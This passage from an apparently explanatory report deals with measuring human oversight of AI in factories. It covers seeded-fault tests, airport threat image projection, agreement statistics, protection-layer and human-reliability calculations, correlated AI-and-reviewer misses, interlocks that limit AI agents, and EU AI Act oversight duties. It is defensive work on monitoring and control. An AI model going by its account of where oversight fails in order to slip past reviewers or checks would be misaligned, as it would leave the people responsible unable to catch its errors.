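At the prices used earlier, a Siemens worker's errors cost about $1,170 per 200 boards with only the score and $405 with the heatmap. In the standard model, a worker without the heatmap could reduce the cost to about $860 at best by rejecting more readily, which would catch 93% of defects and scrap 14% of good boards. On these assumptions, adding the heatmap saves more than twice as much as telling workers to be stricter could.

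The formulas fail if a reviewer catches every defect or rejects nothing, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of defective and good items. A worker who judged all 28 defective and 172 good boards correctly would then have a sensitivity of 4.9. But the correction also gives a sensitivity of about 0.6 to the Siemens worker who approved all 200 boards, although that worker showed no ability to tell good boards from defective ones. A plant should therefore look at the raw counts too.

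Hits can also be accidental. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models oversaw other AI systems, counted a "right-reason hit" only if the overseer named the rule that the recommendation had broken. A factory can apply the same test by asking inspectors to mark the defect. An inspector who rejects a cracked board because of a harmless scratch has stopped that board, but will probably miss the next crack.

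### Testing with seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known error that the plant places among real cases. To test whether people catch the AI's mistakes, the plant has to attach a wrong verdict to it, for example by showing a defective board as "good". It also needs some good boards marked as defective, or a reviewer could pass the test by overruling everything. A test could work as follows:

1. The quality engineer collects real faults from customer returns, later tests and the AI's known misses. Every serious type of fault needs its own examples, because someone who finds 59 missing capacitors may still miss a hairline crack.
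2. The engineer hides which cases are tests. Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when, and neither should the supervisor who hands out the work. A seeded picture needs the same lighting, resolution and loading time as the others, so that nobody can recognise it by these signs.
3. Software inserts the faults at random times, including the end of the night shift. If a reviewer audits 200 passed boards a day, 3 seeded faults would make up 1.5% of the pile.
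4. The plant removes every seeded fault afterwards. On a screen this is easy, since only the picture is false, but someone must still review the real board that it replaced. A physical board needs a serial number that the shipping system will refuse, and somebody has to count the test boards in and out.
5. The reviewer learns the result straight away and sees any fault they missed. The engineer looks for patterns across reviewers, because a fault that everyone misses probably points to poor images or instructions.

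Deliberately inserting wrong actions to test reviewers is more dangerous than inserting wrong pictures. A plant that tests whether an operator notices an unsafe oven temperature should use a simulator or have an independent program block the command even if the operator approves it.

The number of faults needed depends on the miss rate the plant wants to rule out. If reviewers catch every seeded fault, the exact form of the 3 ÷ *n* rule for audits gives the number needed for 95% confidence:

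*number of faults = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − miss rate)*

| Miss rate to show | Faults needed if reviewers catch all of them | Faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

At 3 faults a day, a test with 59 faults takes 20 working days and one with 299 takes 100. The plant must set the number beforehand, because otherwise a manager could keep adding faults until the result looks good. Many good reviewers would also fail a small test. Someone who misses 5% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 faults needed to show that their miss rate is below 10%.

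If ten inspectors share the 59 faults, the result measures their average performance and gives little information about any one of them. The faults must also resemble those that occur in production, because a larger sample can't correct for a test that is too easy.

Adding 3 seeded faults to the audit of 200 passed boards makes defective boards about 20 times as common. People miss fewer faults when faults are more common, so the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the rate on days without seeded faults. If the plant seeds faults permanently, the reviewers' actual performance may also improve.

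### Evidence from airport security

Airports have used seeded faults on a large scale for many years. Threat image projection inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. The screener then has to examine the bag again without the fake item.

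In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fake threats a screener must see before the score distinguishes good screeners from poor ones. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This is enough for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

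They found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately describes how reliability grows with the length of a test:

*new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *r* is the old reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and reaching 0.9 takes almost four times as many cases. At 3 seeded faults per shift, a factory would need about 33 shifts to test one inspector on 100 faults, and about 130 shifts to reach a reliability of 0.9.

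The scores also predicted how screeners did when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. This is good evidence that seeded tests measure a real skill. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

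One reason may be that many projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay in plain view. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat on loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. A factory that pastes pictures of cracks onto pictures of good boards could have the same problem, and its inspectors might learn to look for the pasted edges instead of the cracks.

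The tests also became less informative over time. As average scores rose, screeners differed less from each other, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189 per half-year. By the end, more than half of the screeners had seen too few images to reach that reliability. Scores may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they remembered the fake threats. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

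The feedback may also mislead screeners. If nearly all the threats they see are fake, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake item. Buser and colleagues therefore consider the smuggling tests a necessary addition. The factory equivalent would be to send a real defective board down the line occasionally.

The airport results have two gaps for a factory that wants to test human review of AI. The X-ray machines in the study did not detect explosives automatically, so the study measured how well people search but not how they react when a machine gives a wrong verdict. The system also recorded only hits and misses, not false alarms, although a system that shows whole pre-recorded bags could measure all three.

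Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advised airports to pool data and use a large, representative set of threats before judging individual screeners. European rules nevertheless require retraining for screeners who score too low. A factory that retrains inspectors for low scores should first check that they have seen enough cases.

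### Treating the inspector as a measuring instrument

Factories routinely check whether a gauge gives the same reading twice and whether the reading is right. Attribute agreement analysis does the same for people who sort items into categories such as "good" and "defective". In a typical study, several inspectors each judge the same 50 boards three times, in a different random order each time, without seeing their earlier answers.

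Repeatability is the share of boards on which an inspector gives the same answer every time. If this happens on 46 of the 50 boards, repeatability is 92%. Agreement with the reference is the share on which every answer also matches the known correct one. If this happens on 44 boards, agreement is 88%. A plant needs both figures because an inspector who always misses hairline cracks could still have perfect repeatability.

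Kappa is a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most boards are good:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If 10 of 100 boards are defective, an inspector who approves every board has observed and chance agreement of 90%, so kappa is 0. Another inspector finds 8 of the 10 defects and wrongly rejects 2 of the 90 good boards. Observed agreement is then 96% and chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.78.

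By a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.75 is good, so this inspector would pass despite missing a fifth of the defects. If only 1% of the boards were defective, the same inspector's kappa would fall to about 0.39. A single kappa limit is therefore a poor basis for acceptance. A plant should set separate limits for missed defects and rejected good boards, based on the cost of each mistake.

*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) recommends limits of this type for people who inspect injectable medicines. In the qualification test, an inspector should find every critical defect (the most serious class) and a predefined share of the major ones. The limit for rejecting good units might be 5% to 10%. Inspectors should repeat the test at least once a year.

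An agreement study can also show whether a reviewer relies on the picture or on the AI's verdict. The plant shows the reviewer the same picture of a board twice, weeks apart, once with the AI verdict "good" and once with "defective". Since the picture is identical, any consistent difference in the answers comes from the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* used a similar design, keeping each recommendation and its evidence fixed while changing what the overseer saw.

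### The Knapp test

Some defects are so faint that a good inspector finds them only half the time. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, describes visual inspection as always probabilistic, so a simple pass or fail for each unit has drawbacks. The Knapp test instead measures how often people detect a defect in each unit. Manufacturers of injectable medicines use it to decide whether a machine can replace manual inspection.

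La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes a test at a LEO Pharma plant in Vernouillet, France. The company made up a kit in which 10% of the units contained particles of glass, steel, plastic or fibre. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results per unit. The company then sorted the units by how often the inspectors had rejected them:

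| Share of inspections that rejected the unit | Zone |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Accept |
| 30% to below 70% | Grey |
| 70% or more | Reject |

The final result, called reject zone efficiency, is the average detection rate of only the units in the reject zone. Suppose inspectors detect five units 100%, 90%, 74%, 50% and 10% of the time, and only the first three are in the reject zone. The efficiency is (100 + 90 + 74) ÷ 3 = 88%. The machine then inspects the same kit repeatedly, and its average for those three units must be at least 88%.

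The number of runs depends on how many units are in the reject zone and how well people and the machine detect them. If both detect 88% of them, published tables give 12 runs for a kit with 80 such units and 31 for a kit with 30. At 75% detection, a kit with 80 needs 21 runs. Adding defective units to the kit can save a lot of inspection time, but it also makes defects more common than in production. Posset and colleagues mention an upper limit of 25% defective units and say that kits usually contain about 10%, to keep people from rejecting too readily.

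LEO Pharma also checked what the machine had reacted to, because the product can contain harmless bubbles. A machine that rejects a vial because of a bubble has not detected the glass particle in it. This check, which involved about 4,000 image sequences, is equivalent to asking an inspector to mark the defect.

A machine can pass the Knapp test even if it never finds the units in the grey zone, which people reject up to 70% of the time. The test also compares the machine with people working without it, so it does not measure how well people review the machine's verdicts. A plant can measure this by having the inspectors examine the kit again with the machine's verdicts beside it.

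Tests like these are hard to make realistic. According to ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, European rules for sterile medicines require inspectors to qualify under worst-case conditions, including fatigue. Posset and colleagues doubt that an exam can reproduce fatigue, because people who fear for their jobs are nervous and alert. They argue that proper breaks should keep tiredness from becoming a problem. A factory could avoid this dispute by spreading seeded faults over ordinary shifts and comparing the detection rate in the first hour with the rate in the last.

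### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods need reference answers, some of which may be wrong. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors on 1,000 boards and the reviewer catches all of them. If the experts' reference answers are wrong for 10 other boards, the AI appears to have made 30 errors and the reviewer appears to have caught only two thirds of them.

PIC/S draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing suggest verifying test labels through several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. The experts should not see the AI's verdict, since seeing it might give them the same bias that the plant wants to measure. If they disagree about a board, the plant can leave it out of the pass mark but should report how many boards it left out, because review often matters most for doubtful boards.

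Sometimes a plant can't tell until later whether the AI was right, such as when it predicts that a bearing will fail. Acting on the prediction can also destroy the evidence, because a crew that replaces the bearing may never learn how long the old one would have lasted. The plant can have a mechanic examine a sample of the removed bearings, or test reviewers on past cases with known outcomes. If it can do neither, it can report that reviewers overruled the AI, but not that they caught an error.

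### How people can game the measurements

Reviewers may learn to produce whatever number managers reward. A target override rate of 2% encourages them to reject a few cases at random, and a bonus for finding seeded faults encourages them to reject everything doubtful. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake images, which gives screeners a reason to learn what those images look like.

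Managers can also game the tests, for instance by choosing obvious faults before an audit. Ghanem recommends that reviewers and the person accountable for the system be independent of the team that builds or operates the AI. So someone outside the production team should choose the faults and replace them regularly. The plant should publish the false-alarm rate beside the catch rate, and the tests should include good boards with suspicious-looking marks.

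The plant also benefits from using early results to improve images and instructions rather than to punish inspectors. Inspectors who expect to lose pay for each missed fault may warn each other about the tests, and the plant would then lose its best source of information.

### Does the reviewer improve on the AI alone?

To find out, a plant can calculate the overall value of the review step:

*net benefit = harm from AI errors corrected − harm from correct results overruled − cost of review − cost of delay*

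Suppose a reviewer checks the 1,000 maintenance recommendations and overrides 30, of which 14 were wrong and 16 were right. Carrying out a wrong recommendation costs $500, and rejecting a correct one costs $300. Each review takes 3 minutes, or $1.80 of working time, and delays the work at an average cost of $1. For comparison, planners working without the AI carry out 25 unsuitable jobs, leave 20 necessary ones undone and need 5 minutes per case.

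| | AI alone | AI and reviewer | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong jobs carried out | $10,000 | $3,000 | $12,500 |
| Necessary jobs left undone | $0 | $4,800 | $6,000 |
| Working time | $0 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Delay | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,600 | $22,500 |

The reviewer catches 70% of the AI's errors, but the plant loses $600 compared with using the AI alone. Review would save money if the reviewer wrongly rejected fewer than 14 recommendations. Compared with people working alone, the AI also cuts costs by more than half, so a company that compares only the last two columns would conclude that review works very well.

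Harmful overrides are a known concern in medicines manufacturing. Some companies have people re-inspect units that a machine has rejected, and ECA Academy's *FAQs concerning the visual inspection of Parenterals* warns that these inspectors may pass defective units.

To compare the AI's results with and without a reviewer, a plant needs the correct answers only for the cases that the reviewer changed, because the outcome is the same in all the others. Here it would have to investigate 30 recommendations instead of 1,000. On the example inspection line, it would run an electrical test on the roughly 187 flagged boards that the reviewer released. The plant still needs seeded faults or audits to measure the share of AI errors that the reviewer missed, since those errors are among the unchanged cases.

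Measuring how well people inspect without the AI takes more planning. Under the PIC/S draft, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant should measure its inspectors before it installs the AI, while they are still in practice. Ghanem recommends continuing to test how many seeded faults reviewers find without help. If inspectors find 90% of a set of faults unaided and 60% when the AI has passed the boards, its verdict is causing them to miss faults they would find on their own.

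Even with a good baseline, agreement with the AI does not prove that it influenced anyone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the influence by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group that did not. Suppose 40 of 100 inspectors in the control group disagree with the AI about a board, but only 10 of 100 do so after seeing its verdict. By this estimate, the advice changed the judgment of 30 of the 40 inspectors who would otherwise have disagreed, or 75%. If the verdict was wrong, that 75% measures how strongly the AI misleads people on that board.

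Langer and colleagues proposed measuring how an AI system performs with and without oversight, and how long people take to resolve a problem. For decisions that do little harm, a plant can review recommendations in randomly chosen weeks and not in others. For dangerous decisions, it should use recorded cases or a simulator.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, assesses the risk before taking any controls into account, then validates human review as part of the whole workflow. A factory that validated review this way would test its reviewers with the real screen, queue and deadlines, because a reviewer who finds every fault in a quiet office may do much worse with 200 cases waiting.

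An average cost can also hide a rare but severe error. If one of the 14 errors the reviewer caught would have injured someone, the $600 loss is irrelevant. The plant should therefore count severe errors separately, and may find that review is worthwhile only for the few kinds of recommendation that could cause them.

The plant has to repeat the comparison when the AI changes. If an update halves the AI's errors to 10, and the reviewer still catches 70% of them and rejects 16 correct outputs, the AI alone costs $5,000 and the AI with the reviewer costs $9,100.

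## How much risk reduction can a human check be credited with?

Safety engineers in the process industries usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. They give this credit only if the operator has a clear signal, enough time, a practised response and equipment that doesn't depend on whatever went wrong. An operator who relies on an AI system to notice the problem should usually get less credit, because nobody responds to a fault that the AI misses.

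### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. They take the frequency of the event that could start the accident and multiply it by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

*accident frequency = frequency of the starting event × failure probability of safeguard 1 × failure probability of safeguard 2 × …*

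Suppose the fan that removes solvent vapour from a drying oven fails once every ten years. An alarm then sounds, but 1 time in 10 the operator doesn't shut off the heat. A separate interlock also cuts the heat, and it fails 1 time in 100. If the vapour always ignites when both safeguards fail, the expected number of explosions is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or one in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one in 1,000 years.

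*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives guidance on using this method for large fuel tanks. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint industry and government body, wrote it after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Under this guidance, if an accident would kill one person, a frequency between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The oven is at the limit of that standard.

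PSLG accepts a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, so a warning light alone does not qualify. To be independent, it must not share a sensor, a valve or a person with the starting event or with another layer. To be auditable, it must be regularly shown to still work. For people, PSLG calls for a test comparable to a machine's functional test. Seeded faults could provide such a test for reviewers.

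Informal checks get no credit for reducing risk. A mechanic who usually glances at the oven's gauge in passing may prevent an accident, but the plant can't rely on it. A written procedure is not a protection layer either, because it cannot detect a hazard or close a valve.

### The usual credit for an operator

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It says 0.01 may be achievable at best, if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

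For an ordinary alarm, PSLG applies the 0.1 limit to the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and the equipment that the operator uses. A very reliable sensor can't bring the total below 0.1. The credit also depends on several conditions:

- The operator can notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. PSLG tells analysts to consider the least experienced operators and those who have never seen this alarm before.
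- The operating instructions state the correct response, and operators practise it.
- Someone is always present to respond, and the alarm stands out from the others. An alarm flood could therefore invalidate the credit.
- Neither the sensor nor the equipment used in the response is part of what failed. If a valve stuck open and caused the problem, a response that consists of closing that valve doesn't count.

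A company that wants to claim risk reduction by more than a factor of ten has to design and assess the alarm under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) are bands of reliability. SIL 1 covers risk reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000. PSLG agrees with EEMUA that nobody can claim SIL 2 or higher for a safety function that includes an operator's response.

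The 0.1 is a conventional limit, not a measurement of any particular operator. It also applies to answering an alarm with a known response, a different task from searching a circuit board for a faint crack. Inspectors in the Sandia study mentioned earlier missed 20% to 30% of defects, so a plant should use its own measured miss rate for inspection.

### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a specific task under specific conditions. One method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. They then multiply these by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training, procedures and the design of screens and controls.

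For the operator who has to work out why the oven alarm is sounding, the calculation could look like this:

| Conditions | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong or late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, normal stress, adequate screen | 1 | 1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| High stress and a poor screen | 2 × 10 | 20% |
| High stress, a poor screen and barely enough time | 2 × 10 × 10 | 67% |

In the last row, simple multiplication would give 0.01 × 200 = 2, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where *F* is the product of the multipliers:

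*error probability = base × F ÷ (base × (F − 1) + 1)*

Here that is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 67%. Under good conditions, diagnosis and action together have an error probability of about 0.011, far below the usual 0.1. A company should be cautious about claiming this lower figure, because it depends heavily on the analyst's choices. HSE warns that this type of analysis requires an expert and is subject to user error.

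The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) is the best test of such methods. Fourteen operating crews dealt with emergencies in a nuclear power plant simulator in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail. The analysts' methods included SPAR-H and HEART, which also multiplies a base error rate. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the people who evaluated the predictions did not see the crews' results until afterwards.

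In the easier version of one emergency, all 14 crews identified and isolated a leaking steam generator. In the harder version, the radiation readings that would normally point to the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not succeed, although one team of analysts had predicted a failure probability of 0.02. Another team predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for an action that every crew failed and 0.312 for one that no crew failed.

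Both low predictions came from teams that left diagnosis out of the calculation because they assumed that the right written procedure, once opened, would lead the crews to the answer. In SPAR-H, the same assumption would leave a base error probability of only 0.001. A factory could make this mistake by assuming that an operator with an AI's recommendation no longer needs to diagnose anything.

The NRC found that estimates for the same action varied greatly from method to method, and that no method gave consistently cautious or optimistic estimates. Citing the same study, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread of calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which suggests nearly a thousandfold difference.

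With 14 crews, the study could reveal serious underestimates of failure rates for difficult actions but could not check small probabilities. Even if all 14 crews succeed at an action, its true failure rate could be as high as 19%, so the result neither confirms nor refutes an estimate of 1%. The study also covered only nuclear control rooms, where crews follow detailed emergency procedures.

The NRC now has another method, IDHEAS-ECA, which separately evaluates detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. For a factory, these methods are more useful for finding conditions to improve than for justifying a very low failure probability. In the oven example, a better screen reduces the estimated error probability by a factor of ten, and a plant can act on that even if the exact percentages are wrong.

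### When the AI raises the alarm

Suppose the plant replaces the oven's simple alarm with an AI system that looks for unusual patterns in several sensor readings. It detects 93% of upsets, and the operator responds correctly to 90% of its alarms. If the operator has no other sign of trouble, the AI and the operator both have to succeed:

*share of upsets handled = 0.93 × 0.90 = 83.7%*

The combined probability of failure on demand is therefore 16.3%, higher than the usual 10% for an operator with an ordinary alarm. In the oven calculation, this raises the expected frequency of an explosion from once in 10,000 years to about once in 6,100 years.

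An engineer who lists the AI and the operator as two protection layers multiplies the AI's 7% failure rate by the operator's 10% and concludes that both fail only 0.7% of the time. This understates the risk by a factor of 23. The multiplication would be correct if either could prevent the accident alone, but here the operator doesn't know about the 7% of upsets that the AI misses.

Training the operator can't solve this. Even a perfect operator would leave 7% of upsets unhandled. To bring the unhandled share down to 10%, the operator would have to respond correctly to 96.8% of alarms, and frequent false alarms would probably make correct responses less likely.

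A second cue helps more. Suppose a conventional temperature alarm with its own sensor detects 95% of upsets, and its misses are unrelated to the AI's. Only 0.35% of upsets then go undetected. The operator still responds correctly to 90% of the rest, so the combined failure probability is about 10.3%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the operator's response, so a third alarm would reduce it very little. To reduce the risk much further, the plant would need something that acts without the operator.

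Independence is also a problem if the AI both controls and monitors the oven. A drifting sensor could lead the AI to raise the temperature while the oven still looks normal. PSLG gives a similar example, in which a faulty gauge causes a tank to overflow, and allows no credit for an alarm from the same gauge.

The rule can apply to people too. If an operator approved the AI's wrong set point, PSLG's simplest and most cautious approach gives no credit for the same operator responding correctly to the alarm that follows. A company can claim some credit for people correcting their own mistakes, but only if a specialist does a detailed analysis.

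The Halden experiment suggests that this approach is sometimes too strict. Every crew that failed to start an emergency cooling procedure by the first deadline started it later, before the simulated core was damaged. Most analysts had assumed that the first failure made another much more likely, so their predictions were too pessimistic. New information can help people recover. For example, an operator who approved a wrong set point might see smoke an hour later. But the plant should rely on such recovery only if it has shown that the information will arrive in time.

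### Errors that get past both the AI and the reviewer

When a person checks items that the AI has passed, the person can catch errors that the AI missed. The two are still not fully independent, because a faint crack is hard for both to see. Ghanem's paper on AI-written software, mentioned earlier, gives a formula for this, based on older research into software failures. Applied to inspection, Ghanem's formula is:

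*escape rate = AI's average miss rate × reviewer's average miss rate + covariance*

The covariance measures whether the AI and the reviewer tend to miss the same cases. It is zero if their miss rates are unrelated from one defect to the next, and positive if defects that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Here is an example in which the AI misses 7% of defects and the reviewer misses 10%:

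| Type of defect | Share of defects | AI misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Faint | 10% | 52% | 55% | 28.6% |
| All | 100% | 7% | 10% | 2.95% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.7%, so the covariance is 2.25 percentage points. The plant would expect 7 escapes among 1,000 defective boards but would get about 30, nearly all with faint defects. In this example, neither the AI nor the reviewer influences the other's decisions.

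Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a coincident-failure ratio:

*coincident-failure ratio = observed escape rate ÷ (AI's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate)*

A ratio of 1 means that the AI and the reviewer fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail on the same cases. In the example it is 2.95 ÷ 0.7 = 4.2. The plant has to measure the reviewer's miss rate on faults chosen without regard to what the AI misses. Ghanem proposed the ratio for software security, where one AI model writes code and another model or a person looks for flaws. Plants would have to test whether it also works for factory inspection.

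A second human reviewer doesn't remove the problem. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent failures would explain. A second AI model may be no better, since models from different companies often learn from overlapping data. Ghanem also cites research that found that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

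### How seeing the verdict first creates correlation

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before looking at the board may search less carefully when the verdict is "good", and so miss more defects on the boards where the AI has missed one. Ghanem argues that the reviewer's errors are then no longer independent of the AI's.

In the flight simulation described earlier, students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the computer aid and 3% without it. The gap may be larger or smaller for an inspector who has one picture to check and no joystick to operate.

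A plant can separate this effect from the difficulty of the defects by giving reviewers three sets of defective boards. Suppose they miss:

- 10% of defects that the plant chose independently of the AI, with no verdict shown
- 20% of defects that the AI missed, with the verdict hidden
- 30% of equally difficult defects that the AI missed, with the verdict "good" shown

Reviewers are twice as likely to miss a defect the AI missed as they are to miss other defects, and showing them the AI's verdict multiplies that likelihood by 1.5. The coincident-failure ratio is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3. Hiding the verdict would reduce the ratio to 2. To reduce it further, the plant would have to give the reviewer different evidence, such as an X-ray.

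This test needs many boards. If reviewers miss 6 of 20 defects that the AI missed, their true miss rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The ratio could then be from about 1.2 to 5.4, even if the plant knew the 10% exactly.

Plants that can't collect enough cases can at least judge how dependent the reviewer is. PSLG describes four levels of dependence for one worker checking another, without giving probabilities for them. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to AI inspection:

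| Dependence on the first decision | PSLG's description | Example with an AI camera |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No reason why the checker should find the error | The reviewer sees only the AI's verdict and written explanation |
| High | The checker can work out the answer but will probably make the same error | The reviewer sees the AI's photograph with its verdict |
| Moderate | A weak link, or a moderate chance of the same error | The reviewer judges a new photograph before seeing the verdict |
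| Low | Enough independence, and a check designed to reveal errors | A technician tests the board electrically without knowing the verdict |

PSLG tells analysts to claim no risk reduction from a check unless they can convincingly explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person did not. A checker can even make the first person less careful, because that person expects someone else to catch mistakes. Engineers in a factory might similarly accept a weaker AI model because they know a person will review its output.

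### Functional-safety standards and AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both require engineers to set a reliability target for each safety function and show that the design, installation, testing and maintenance meet it. According to HSE, IEC 61508 is more demanding for components whose behaviour is not well defined. This is a difficulty for neural networks because their developers can't list every input that would make them fail.

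The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only briefly. It lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for software at SIL 2 and above, but does not ban AI in general. A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, *Functional safety and AI systems*, discusses modern AI but sets no binding requirements. It divides AI into three groups: AI that can meet existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also describes designs in which a conventional system supervises the AI and keeps it within safe limits.

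A plant may therefore use AI near a safety function but can rarely claim much risk reduction for it. PSLG allows at most a factor of ten for any instrument-based protection that does not comply with IEC 61511. Under that rule, an AI system that detects 93% of upsets and shuts off the heat by itself would count as failing 10% of the time, even though it misses only 7%. To show by testing alone that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the plant would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure and would have to repeat them after each change to the model.

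### Interlocks instead of human checks

An interlock is usually easier to justify than a human check when a simple measurement can identify the danger. It has few parts, engineers know how those parts fail, and a technician can test the whole chain from sensor to valve. It can also stop a bad command from a person or a control system, so it is well suited to limiting an AI agent. For fuel tanks, PSLG requires overfill protection of at least SIL 1 and prefers it to be automatic and separate from the ordinary gauge.

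PSLG's worked examples also show that an operator takes longer than an automatic trip to stop the flow of fuel. In one example, fuel enters a tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic trip stops the flow within 2 minutes, after 40 cubic metres have entered and raised the level by 8 centimetres. An operator responding to an alarm takes 5 minutes, which lets in 100 cubic metres and raises the level by 20 centimetres. In another example, a company timed its staff in emergency exercises and allows 10 minutes for the response at every tank.

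Interlocks have weaknesses too. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, argues that automatic trips as well as alarms achieve less risk reduction than expected because of what people do or fail to do. Maintenance is an example. An interlock's fault may stay hidden until someone tests it, so its average failure probability depends on the time between tests:

*average failure probability ≈ rate of hidden faults × time between tests ÷ 2*

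If the oven's interlock develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and a technician tests it every year, its failure probability is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, as assumed earlier. If the technician tests it only every five years, the probability rises to 0.05. Switching the interlock off for 1% of operating hours, perhaps because it keeps stopping production needlessly, would add another 0.01.

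An interlock also covers only what engineers thought to measure. It can cut the heat when the airflow is too low, but it can't detect an unfamiliar smell or assess whether a hairline crack matters. A plant can ask people to look for such problems without taking credit for their checks in the calculation. For the oven, it could claim only the interlock's factor of 100 and treat anything the operator and the AI catch as extra margin. The expected frequency would then be once in 1,000 years, so the plant would need a second independent automatic safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1 to return to once in 10,000 years.

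## What do laws and standards ask an operator to show?

Laws and standards mostly require an operator to show that someone is responsible for reviewing the AI and has the means to intervene. They rarely require evidence of how many errors that person catches. The European Union's AI Act requires "effective" oversight of some systems but sets no detection rate, and most quality inspection falls outside the requirement. Draft European rules for medicines factories go further by calling for some companies to monitor the reviewer's performance.

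A shift plan can prove that a reviewer exists. Training records and a working stop button are evidence that the reviewer can act. To show that the reviewer catches errors, a plant needs results from cases with known answers, such as faults introduced on purpose.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that buys a system is a deployer, and one that builds its own can be both. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act defines as "high-risk".

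According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the rule as it stood in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. They must enable the reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

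- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The Act's definition of automation bias mentions only reliance on the system's output. In the flight simulation described earlier, people also missed events because the computer aid gave no prompt. A provider that warned only about wrong recommendations would therefore leave out the risk of missing events when the system gives no prompt.

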